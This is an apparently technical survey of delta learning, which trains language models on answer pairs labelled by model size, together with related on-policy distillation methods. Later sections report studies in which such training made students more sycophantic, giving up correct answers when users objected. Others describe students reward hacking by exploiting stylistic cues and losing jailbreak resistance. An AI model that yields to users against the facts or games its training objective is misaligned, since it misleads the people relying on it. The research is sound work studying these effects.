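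The two models in each pair differ in size, but both had been trained to follow instructions, and the larger one usually answered the user better. The concern that a larger base model may only be better at predicting web pages therefore applies less here.

Geng and colleagues checked the size labels, which prefer the larger model's answer, by having GPT-4o judge the same Qwen 2.5 pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the size labels 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels instead gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from training on the size labels. The size labels could well agree with people less often than with GPT-4o, since GPT-4 was earlier estimated to agree with human annotators only about 65% of the time.

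Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They replaced the answers in the judged preference data for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with answers from fixed pairs of Qwen3, OLMo 2 or Gemma 2 models. The original data raised the model's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other students, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from a pair of Qwen3 models than from the judged data, and the pair made three of them worse. Curci and colleagues attribute this to differences in style that reveal which model wrote an answer.

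The two studies used different students and different pairs of models, and Curci and colleagues did not try Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. A well-chosen pair can therefore match a judged dataset, but a developer can't assume that any larger and smaller model from the same family will.

### How large the delta should be

Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on all 21 pairs of the seven Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each pair's delta as the difference between the two models' average scores from GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5.

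The student's performance rose with the delta up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend, and both datasets had deltas beyond the point where the gains stop, which helps explain why such different data gave similar results.

Better chosen answers also helped, but they added little once the chosen model was about as good as the student. Pairs with Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the chosen model helped less than expected from their delta, perhaps because that model was far worse than the student. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model better than the student. Even SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers improved the student less than DPO with the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen ones. The student had already been through SFT on strong data, so further SFT may have had little to add.

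Training on two of the 21 pairs left the student worse than before. Both pairs took their chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and their rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. During training on these pairs, the student's probabilities for both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Geng and colleagues suggest that the fall is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student is then learning to avoid good behaviour.

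Geng and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it. It is also incomplete, because the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models give good answers too, yet training on that pair did not push the student below its starting point. Geng and colleagues leave open which properties of a delta, apart from its size, make it useful.

### Why two worse teachers can help

To show how a student can learn from two teachers that are both worse than itself, Geng and colleagues prove a theorem about logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each input is a list of d random numbers, which can be pictured as a point in d dimensions. A flat boundary through the origin separates the points labelled 1 from those labelled 0. A model is a direction at right angles to its own boundary, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between this direction and the correct one:

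accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

The example below has a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%.

| Model | Accuracy | Angle to the correct direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 80% | 36° | α₀ = 0.809 |
| Better teacher | 70% | 54° | α_c = 0.588 |
| Worse teacher | 60% | 72° | α_r = 0.309 |

Both teachers label every input. Training raises the student's probability for the better teacher's label and lowers it for the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from inputs on which they disagree. On average, each step moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, both scaled to length 1.

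That difference has a component of 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279 along the correct direction. It is positive because one teacher is better than the other, however bad both of them are. But the difference also contains the teachers' errors, meaning the parts of their directions at right angles to the correct one. The student improves at first if

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ × overlap > 0

where the overlap is the inner product of the student's error with the difference between the teachers' errors. It is positive when training would push the student further into its existing mistakes. The useful signal is 0.279 × (1 − 0.809²), or about 0.096. It shrinks as the student gets better, because there is less left to correct.

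In two dimensions, the overlap can outweigh a signal of 0.096. Suppose the student is 36° to the left of the correct direction, the better teacher is 54° to the left and the worse teacher is 72° to the right. Moving towards the better teacher and away from the worse one takes the student further left. The overlap is about 1.03 and κ is about −0.74, so the student gets worse even though the labels favour the better teacher.

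Such accidents become rare in high dimensions because two random directions are nearly at right angles. If the teachers are drawn at random with the accuracies above, the second term of κ has a standard deviation of about 0.2 in 10 dimensions but only 0.013 in 2,000. Geng and colleagues' bound guarantees that at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student when d is above 2,000. Language models have billions of parameters, but their errors are not random directions.

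The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. Its size depends on how the teachers' errors relate to each other, and we can calculate it for the same three models. The table assumes that the student's error is at right angles to both teachers' errors.

| Teachers' errors | Student's best accuracy during training | Accuracy if training never stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to each other | 80.2% | 57% |
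| In the same direction | 87.4% | 85% |

When the teachers' errors are unrelated, the student gains 0.2 percentage points and then loses far more if training continues, because it learns the better teacher's mistakes and the reverse of the worse teacher's. When the teachers make the same mistakes to different degrees, most of the error cancels in the subtraction. Karras and colleagues found the same condition in image models, where guidance worked only if the weak model had the strong model's fault more severely. This is a reason to take both models from the same family, as Geng and colleagues did.

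Delta learning is most worrying when the student has a fault that the better teacher shows more strongly than the worse one, because training then makes the student's fault worse. If larger models tend to have more of that fault, choosing a bigger teacher won't help.

### Deltas between reasoning models

The original experiments used models that answer directly. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, using 16,500 mathematics problems as prompts. Training Nemotron to prefer the answers of s1-7B to those of s1-3B, two small reasoning models, helped about as much as training it to prefer correct to incorrect solutions by the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. SFT on s1-7B's answers alone made Nemotron worse.

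Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and replaced the chosen model with better ones, up to 49 billion parameters. Mathematics scores hardly changed, perhaps because the student was already good at it. Scores on science and programming, which were not in the training data, rose steadily as the gap between the chosen and rejected models widened. A language-model judge also found a growing difference in reasoning quality between the chosen and rejected answers. For how well each step followed from the last, the chosen answers' lead grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on a five-point scale.

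Because larger models solve more problems, Lee and colleagues tested whether the delta consists mainly of differences in the correctness of final answers. They paired solutions from a single 4-billion-parameter model and varied which of them were correct. The student scored about 71.1% in mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Preferring correct solutions over incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse preference helped.

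Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But both solutions in each pair came from the same model, and there is no obvious reason why an incorrect solution should contain better reasoning than a correct one. Part of the gain may therefore come from preference training on such text in general, whichever solution is labeled "chosen". The judge's ratings were still useful for picking data, since training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rated differences worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

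### Olmo 3's preference data

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning at a larger scale to build its openly documented Olmo 3 models. Its earlier method had a judge rank answers from many models, but there were few models with openly readable reasoning to use this way. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, the institute took all chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and all rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, for 200,000 prompts (*Olmo 3*, 2025). It removed chosen answers that covered unsuitable topics or mentioned other developers' models, but did not filter the rejected ones, since their flaws might add to the contrast.

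| Model | Average over 10 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same, after more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| The same, after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Unlike in Geng and colleagues' main experiment, the model that wrote the preferred answers was much better than the student, yet training the student to imitate it lowered every score. The developers suspect that the student had already learned from better data. DPO on the same answers brought the largest gains in competition mathematics, logic puzzles and programming. However, the IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2, so learning to prefer the larger model's reasoning evidently didn't make the student follow users' exact instructions more closely.

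The gain from DPO also remained after reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning raised the SFT model's average from 70.1 to 71.9 and the DPO model's from 72.7 to 74.1. The developers tuned the amount of preference data and found that stopping early was important, as in the logistic-regression example.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, many more models were available to write answers. The developers therefore supplemented their size-labelled pairs with pairs ranked by a language-model judge, and report that the two kinds brought complementary gains. They also added multi-turn conversations and encouraged shorter answers. The 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.8% to 43.3% after this stage.

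### Merging several deltas

A student trained on a single pair of models can learn only from how the two differ. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, combine several pairs, each from a different family and each worse than the student. They train a separate LoRA adapter for each pair, a small set of extra weights that changes the student's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. They then merge the adapters into one.

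Separately trained adapters can represent similar changes in differently oriented coordinates, so averaging them directly can cancel useful parts. Sun and colleagues' Geometric Alignment Merging splits each adapter into two sets of directions and a matrix that connects them. It rotates the directions to match those of a reference adapter as closely as possible, adjusts the matrix to keep the adapter's effect unchanged, and averages the corresponding parts across adapters.

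They tested the approach on Qwen3 8B with three pairs for reasoning and four for search, where a model looks up documents to answer a question.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single pair | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| Two pairs, one after the other | 71.0 | 47.9 |
| All pairs mixed together | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Separate adapters, simple average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
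| Separate adapters, aligned and averaged | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Training on the pairs one after another left the student worse than before, and mixing all the data was worse than using the best pair alone. Training separate adapters worked better, although for reasoning, simply averaging them was still worse than using the best pair alone. Longer training does not fully explain the gain in search, since mixed training took about as many steps as all the adapters combined.

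The logistic-regression example offers part of an explanation. If several pairs of teachers have unrelated errors, averaging their differences keeps the useful component and shrinks the errors. With four such pairs, the student's best accuracy rises from 80.2% to 80.8%. But mixing the data should have the same effect in that simple model, so the example can't explain why separate training worked better. Sun and colleagues think the pairs taught different skills. After training on a pair of Search-R1 models, the student adapted its searches in 89% of cases and checked its information in 5%. After training on a Qwen3 pair, it adapted its searches in 15% and checked its information in 76%. With the two adapters merged, it adapted its searches in 57% and checked its information in 61%.

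Sun and colleagues also checked the size labels against known correct answers, which few studies of this kind do. In most pairs, comparing the final answers didn't show which response was better, usually because both were wrong. In the other 18% to 24%, the larger model was right in 84.5% to 89.1% of the search pairs but only about 66% to 67% of the reasoning pairs. Training still worked despite these errors, which is consistent with the theorem, since the theorem requires only that the better teacher be right more often.

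Not every pair of models from the same family was useful. Training the student to prefer the 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch model's answers to the 3-billion-parameter model's lowered its score on a set of multi-step questions by 1.3 points. ZeroSearch models learn to search with another language model standing in for the search engine. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two models were given questions of different difficulty during this training and so came to differ in ways unrelated to quality. They saw a similar failure with another family, whose models had learned by searching their own knowledge, and they have no test to identify such pairs in advance.

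## Sycophancy and style in pairs labelled by model size

Delta learning can work because the larger model usually writes better answers, but size labels also favour that model's other traits. One 2026 paper found that students trained on such pairs became much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. Another from the same year traced poor benchmark results to stylistic habits that reveal which model wrote an answer.

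### Giving in to the user

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Camila Blank and colleagues, measures sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer because the user objects. The study did not cover flattery, another kind of sycophancy.

Their test has two turns. The user asks a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, and the model answers. The user then objects with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." None of the challenges includes an alternative answer. The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of challenges that make the model switch to a wrong answer, averaged over 1,000 questions. All 49 models in the study answered these questions correctly at first, so the rates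 don't reflect differences in what the models knew. Only 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 questions met that condition, so the ones used are also easy.

Blank and colleagues applied the test to each training stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The model's preference data contained 125,000 pairs labelled by model size, with Qwen3 32B's answers chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000 pairs, with answers drawn from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were multi-turn conversations.

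| Training | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on all the preference data | 31.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on the size-labelled pairs only | 38.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on the size-labelled pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The rate more than doubled in the DPO stage, and the size-labelled pairs had the larger effect. (The paper's main text gives 35% for these pairs, but 38.1% is consistent with the other averages in its detailed results.) Reversing the labels almost eliminated the behaviour, so the direction of the preference caused the change, rather than the prompts or DPO in general. However, the student trained on reversed labels fell from 56.3% to 39.3% accuracy on the whole of MMLU, largely because it had picked up the smaller model's wordy style and often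 hit the length limit before answering.

The result was similar for a second student, Tülu 3 8B. Its rate had fallen from 11.4% to 7.0% when its developers trained it on judged preference pairs. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

The results depend heavily on how the challenge is worded, though. In a further test where the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 7B gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so DPO made the model more compliant only when the objection was vague. The gap between the teachers also depended on the wording. Qwen3 0.6B gave in to only 0.6% of the vague challenges, compared with 13.6% for Qwen3 32B, but when the user named an answer the figures were 59.1% and 54.0%. The small model may have resisted vague objections because it ignored them, not because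 it was more confident in its answers.

### The teachers' rates and the student's

To find out what determines the student's rate, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more versions of Olmo 3 7B, each on answers from a different pair of teachers. The nine teachers came from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, and each pair came from a single family.

The predictor was the logarithm of the chosen teacher's rate divided by the rejected teacher's rate. This follows from the log-ratio reward that size labels contain. If the larger model gives in 20 times as often as the smaller one, the log-ratio for giving in is high, even if the larger model seldom gives in. The predictor accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76).

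Larger teachers usually had higher rates, so size could also explain much of this correlation. The most informative pairs are those in which the larger teacher was no more sycophantic than the smaller one.

| Chosen teacher (its own rate) | Rejected teacher (its own rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
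| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The student's sycophancy rate started at 12.5%. Preferring the larger OLMo 2 model barely changed it, while preferring the smaller, more sycophantic one raised it, so size was not the cause of the increase in this family. In the Qwen3 pairs, however, preferring the 14-billion-parameter model nearly doubled the student's rate, even though that model was slightly less sycophantic than the 4-billion-parameter one.

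The published rates also allow a comparison of size and sycophancy as explanations. Across the 15 new pairs and the original one, the logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' parameter counts gives an R² of about 0.82, slightly better than the ratio of their sycophancy rates. Without the six pairs that include Qwen3 0.6B, R² falls to about 0.50 for size and 0.18 for sycophancy. The samples are small and some pairs are reversals of others, so the comparison can't show that size is the cause. But it suggests that the student learned something broader than the teachers' readiness to give in, such as paying more attention to the user's latest message, and that this trait tends to grow with model size.

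As a remedy, Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy. Qwen3 14B and 4B had similar rates, but their students still ended up at 24.5% and 6.6%.

### Why imitation transferred less

SFT on the chosen answers from Olmo 3's preference data raised the rate only to 21.3%. Six other contrastive methods, including SimPO, raised it at least as high as DPO had.

A student that imitated Qwen3 32B perfectly would give in 13.6% of the time, hardly more than the 12.5% it started from. A contrastive method instead learns from the difference between the teachers. Qwen3 32B's odds of giving in are about 26 times those of Qwen3 0.6B. If that contrast carried over fully to these conversations, the ideal DPO solution with β = 1 would multiply the student's original odds by 26, raising its rate to about 79%. The trained student stayed far below that rate but still gave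 in much more often than either teacher. The student in Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings overshot its examples in the same way.

This doesn't explain why SFT had any effect. Half of the chosen answers came from the judged pairs, whose authors included many other models, and some of those may have been more sycophantic than Qwen3 32B.

### Data without visible examples

None of the preference data shows a model giving in to a mistaken user. Only 4% of the conversations have several turns, and Blank and colleagues found 11 in which the user corrects a factual point. In those, both answers make the requested correction, and the chosen one is better.

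To check whether the chosen answers agreed with users more often in general, the researchers had Anthropic's Sonnet 5 rate how far each answer endorsed the user's stance. The chosen answers agreed very slightly less than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Judging by the content of the answers, the data should have taught the student to contradict mistaken users.

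Blank and colleagues then tried to find the responsible pairs by two methods:

- **Probe-based data attribution** compares the model's internal activations before and after DPO to find a direction that represents the change in behaviour. It then looks for pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differ in that direction. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although the method's developers had removed 63% of another unwanted behaviour by dropping 30,000.
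- **Logit-linear selection** measures how much more probable each answer becomes when the model has an instruction to yield to social pressure. It favours pairs where this helps the chosen answer more than the rejected one. With Olmo 3's own training settings, the top 25,000 pairs made a student no more sycophantic than 25,000 random ones did, and removing them from the data did not help.

When the student was trained on random samples of the size-labelled pairs, its rate rose with the sample size, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000, 31.1% with 75,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. If every pair pushes the student slightly in the same direction, removing some of them mainly shortens the training. A developer would have to discard most of the size-labelled data to bring the rate back near its starting point, and would presumably lose much of the benefit as well.

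It is not yet known how a trait can pass through answers that don't display it. The log-ratio reward assigns a value to every possible text, but the labels determine that value only for answers like those in the training data. How the student responds when a user objects depends on how it generalises from those answers. The experiments show this transfer in students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on one multiple-choice test.

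### Style as a clue to the label

Style is easier to trace because it is visible in the answers. Curci and colleagues derived how well a single stylistic feature, such as bullet points, predicts the label when the same two models write every pair.

Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the rejected model in 30%, independently. Someone guessing which answer is the chosen one could pick the one with bullet points, and toss a coin if both or neither have them.

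- Only the chosen answer has bullet points in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and the guess is right.
- Only the rejected answer has them in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of pairs, and the guess is wrong.
- The answers match in the remaining 38% of pairs, and the guess is right half the time.

The accuracy is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75. In general, writing p_c and p_r for how often the chosen and rejected models use the feature,

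accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p_c − p_r|

The formula doesn't depend on the amount of data, so collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken the clue. Averaging across subjects can also hide the clue. If the larger model uses a feature far more often than the smaller one in mathematics but far less often in code, the overall gap may be zero, but a student that recognises the subject can still use the feature to predict the label.

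With many pairs of models, the gap in the formula becomes the average gap over all the pairs. If the chosen model uses bullet points more often in some pairs and less often in others, those gaps partly cancel. Gaps in a feature that better models generally use more often, such as longer explanations, won't cancel.

In the pairs that Curci and colleagues generated, the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models wrote the longer answer 81% to 87% of the time. In the original data, written by many models and ranked by a judge, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs. The larger OLMo 2 models did not write longer answers, but formatting still distinguished their answers from the smaller model's. A simple classifier used only 11 features of answers to school math problems, including bold text and how the final answer was marked. For one pair of OLMo 2 models, it had an 83% chance of ranking a randomly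 selected chosen answer above a randomly selected rejected one. For another pair, which the researchers picked as an extreme case, the figure was 100%.

### Benchmark results and the partial remedy

Curci and colleagues ran their main tests on six chat models. They then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the original preference data was made, to rule out a mismatch between the prompts and the students. The five single pairs still did far worse than the judged data. On average, they changed the model's mean score over four benchmarks by −0.14 points.

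| Source of the answers | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |

During training, students learned to tell chosen from rejected answers much more accurately with single pairs than with the original data, a difference of about 27%, but their benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the student satisfies the training objective by exploiting style instead of learning quality. The result fits that account but doesn't prove it, because a judge's labels can be inconsistent, which also makes them harder to learn. The researchers didn't test whether removing the style differences restored performance, because the relevant features vary by subject and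 can't all be listed in advance.

An indirect test of the idea used more generators and no judge. One version took answers from the seven models already used and always preferred the larger model's answer. Another took answers from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores, since size is a poor guide to quality across model families. The table shows average changes over seven benchmarks.

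| Student | Single pairs, average | Seven generators | Nine generators | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

On average, using nine generators closed a little over a quarter of the gap between single pairs and the judged data. This may overstate the effect of diversity, because that version also changed how the answers were ranked, and the benchmarks used for the ranking were also used to evaluate the students. Most of the extra improvement was in following instructions. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on IFEval but lost 3.1 on GSM8K.

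Olmo 3 was also less sycophantic after training on judged data from many models (21.1%) than after training on the size-labelled pairs (38.1%). Using data from a wider range of models may therefore help with both problems, but neither study separates this effect from the judge's.

### Why size labels worked elsewhere

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched judged datasets with answers from a single pair of small models. The conflict is clearest within the OLMo 2 family. The 7-billion-parameter SFT model gained an average of 6.1 points on IFEval, TruthfulQA, MATH and GSM8K when trained to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to the 1.5B model's. The 1-billion-parameter SFT model gained nothing on almost the same tests from the pairs that Curci and colleagues tried.

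| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main students | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, OLMo-2-7B-SFT | OLMo2-1B-SFT and six chat models of 1.5B to 8B |
| Pairs of generators | Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, up to 3B | Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, up to 32B |
| Loss | DPO, normalised for length | DPO, normalised for length |
| β | 5 or 10 | 5 or 10 |
| Training pairs | 100,000 to 264,806, in batches of 32 | About 128,000, in batches of 128 |
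| Learning rates tried | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ |

Both studies used the same loss with the same values of β, so the loss can't explain the conflict. Geng and colleagues also found a gain of 5.2 points with SimPO.

The choice of student models partly explains this. Six of the seven in the newer study were finished chat models, which have less to gain from preference training. When Geng and colleagues trained a finished chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on weak pairs, it improved by only about half a point, similar to the gains from single pairs in the newer study. But this doesn't account for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which had no prior preference training and benefited greatly from the judged data.

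The choice of generators may explain the harm to that student. In both OLMo 2 pairs, the rejected answers came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the student, which scores 67.5% on GSM8K compared with the student's 51.9%. DPO was therefore training the student to avoid a better model's answers. Gemma 2 9B, the rejected model in another pair, is better still. All three of these pairs made the student worse, while the two that rejected the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B helped slightly. Geng and colleagues had used a rejected model much weaker than the student, and saw harm when both generators were much stronger than it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 2 32B over 1B was the most helpful of the five pairs for Qwen2 1.5B, which is also worse than OLMo2-1B-Instruct at GSM8K.

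Differences in style may also have been smaller or less harmful in the successful pairs. Qwen 2.5 3B's chosen answers averaged 709 tokens, compared with 777 for the rejected ones, so a student trained on these pairs couldn't do well by learning that longer is better. Nobody has measured how well formatting predicts the label in those pairs.

Poor chosen answers are an unlikely cause of the failures, although *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the chosen answers matters more than the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Pairs with Qwen3 32B or Gemma 2 27B as the chosen model did no better than the others here, and Geng and colleagues succeeded with a 3-billion-parameter chosen model.

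Tuning may have widened the difference. Geng and colleagues tried several dataset sizes and kept the best of five random seeds for their best setup, as Tülu 3's developers had done. They also used smaller batches, so their student received at least three times as many updates. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ often badly damaged students trained on single pairs, so they added much lower rates for those pairs. With only 1,000 updates, a very low rate leaves a model almost unchanged, which could explain why so many of their results are close to zero. Curci and colleagues see this sensitivity to the learning rate as evidence that single pairs are harder to learn from safely.

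Finally, the studies used different kinds of tests. The largest gain for Tülu-3-8B-SFT was on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and may favour the style of the chosen model. The newer study used only tests with objective scoring, where a change of style that counted as an improvement in the first study could make no difference. Still, Geng and colleagues also found clear gains on objective tests, and Lee and colleagues found them in mathematics with a fixed pair of small reasoning models, so size labels can teach real skills. Whether they do seems to depend on the match between the student and the two generators, but no one has yet run the decisive experiment of training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the Qwen 2.5 pair.

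### A reward for every difference

Sycophancy and formatting both follow from the reward that best fits size labels, which is the log-ratio of the larger model's probability to the smaller one's. In the bullet-point example, an answer with bullet points has a reward of log(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98, and one without them has a reward of log(0.2 / 0.7) = −1.25. If the two answers are otherwise equal, the difference of 2.23 gives the one with bullet points a 90% chance of being chosen under the Bradley-Terry formula. This is exactly how often it is labelled as the chosen answer when only one answer has bullet points (56 of every 62 pairs).

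The calculation would be the same for correct arithmetic. The labels don't show the student that one difference is an improvement and the other a habit. A trait also gets a large reward if it is rare in both models but much rarer in the smaller one, as sycophantic agreement was in Qwen3.

Training on pairs labelled by model size can also make a model less safe. Geng and colleagues tested Tülu-3-8B-SFT on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Its resistance score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 out of 100 after training on their best pair. They suspect this happened because the chosen model, Qwen 2.5 3B, was easier to jailbreak than the rejected one, with a score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. That difference can explain only part of the drop, however, because resistance also fell to 82.0 with a Llama pair whose larger model was the more resistant, and to 79.1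 with the original judged data.

More targeted remedies add an opposing signal. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted feature. Each answer is equally likely to be labelled "chosen", so training on ties teaches the student to ignore the feature. Ties are most useful when the student strongly prefers one answer, and they have no effect if it already gives both the same implicit reward.

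The researchers tested this on a model trained to recommend hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, tended to go with better hotels in the training data and with worse ones in the test data. Adding 500 ties chosen for their large differences in implicit reward gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. The experiment was artificial because the researchers knew which details were irrelevant and could change them freely.

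*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) addresses a related problem in pairs whose chosen answers are reference answers and whose rejected answers come from the student. Many of the rejected answers are factually correct and differ from the chosen ones only in style. Dropping those pairs would leave the style signal in all the others, which may also be why filtering failed to reduce sycophancy. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead reverse the labels of the style-only pairs and weight them so that their style signal cancels that of the factual pairs. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, so the total style signal is 2 × 1 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. The cancellation is exact only on average, at the start of training, and if style differs in the same way in every pair.

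Both remedies are more complicated than labelling pairs by model size alone. Reversing pairs requires a judge to decide which answers are equally good, and using ties requires someone to identify the unwanted feature and change it without affecting quality. A developer can do that for headings or emojis, but it is much harder for sycophantic agreement, because the answers that transmitted it to Olmo 3 showed no visible sign of it.

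## On-policy distillation from the difference between two weaker models

Size labels only mark which of two finished answers is preferred, whereas on-policy distillation (OPD) gives the student a training signal at every token. The student writes its own answers, a teacher model computes next-token probabilities at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In 2026, several research groups replaced the single teacher with the difference between two models, both of which may be weaker than the student.

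### Training on the student's own answers

In ordinary distillation, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. This text rarely contains the student's typical mistakes, so the student gets little practice at continuing after one. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student writes the text and the teacher scores it at each position. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, but it often gives a single reward for a whole answer, based for example on whether the final result is correct.

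The usual loss at each position is KL(student ‖ teacher), which is the student's log-probability minus the teacher's, averaged over all tokens using the student's probabilities as weights. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the student's log-probability is 1.39 higher, and training lowers it.

Alibaba used OPD to pass abilities from its largest Qwen3 model to smaller ones. But the largest model has no larger teacher. A weaker teacher is a poor substitute, because a student that matched it perfectly would become just as weak.

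### A teacher built from three models

Yu and colleagues avoid this limit with weak-to-strong on-policy distillation (W2S-OPD). Their teacher's logits are those of a frozen copy of the student plus α times the difference between the logits of two smaller models. At α = 1, this is the same sum that emulated fine-tuning uses to steer a model as it generates text. W2S-OPD trains the student to match the teacher, so the small models aren't needed after training.

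The table shows the calculation for two tokens, with invented probabilities and α at 1.

| Token | Student at the start | Stronger small model | Weaker small model | Ratio of small models | Constructed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.27 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.73 |

None of the three models gives the second token the highest probability. But the constructed teacher does, because the token's probability is much higher under the stronger small model than under the weaker one.

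Matching this teacher is the same as maximising a reward while staying close to the starting model. This follows from the derivation behind DPO, with the student's starting distribution p_base as the reference model, the log-ratio r of the two small models as the reward, and α in place of 1/β. For any next-token distribution q, the objective is

J(q) = average of r under q − (1/α) KL(q ‖ p_base)

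J equals a constant minus (1/α) KL(q ‖ p_T), where p_T is the constructed teacher. Any step that reduces the student's KL divergence from the teacher therefore raises J proportionally. This result holds at each position separately and doesn't guarantee the best possible total over a whole answer.

Direct-OPD, published in the same month, has the same kind of target but uses only training contrasts. According to *D2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026), Direct-OPD adjusts the strength of the KL penalty during training, whereas W2S-OPD keeps α fixed.

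### Three contrasts compared

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the training contrast (Qwen3 4B after and before reinforcement learning), the size contrast (Qwen3 4B and 0.6B) and a hint contrast. The hint contrast compares a 4B model that has a correct hint about the solution in its prompt with the same model given a wrong hint in the same format.

The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks. The middle columns are for the better small model by itself, without hints.

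| Training signal | Small model, mathematics | Small model, code | Student, mathematics | Student, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Hint contrast | 14.9 | 54.8 | 18.4 | 58.7 |
| Size contrast | 14.9 | 54.8 | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| Training contrast | 48.8 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 60.9 |
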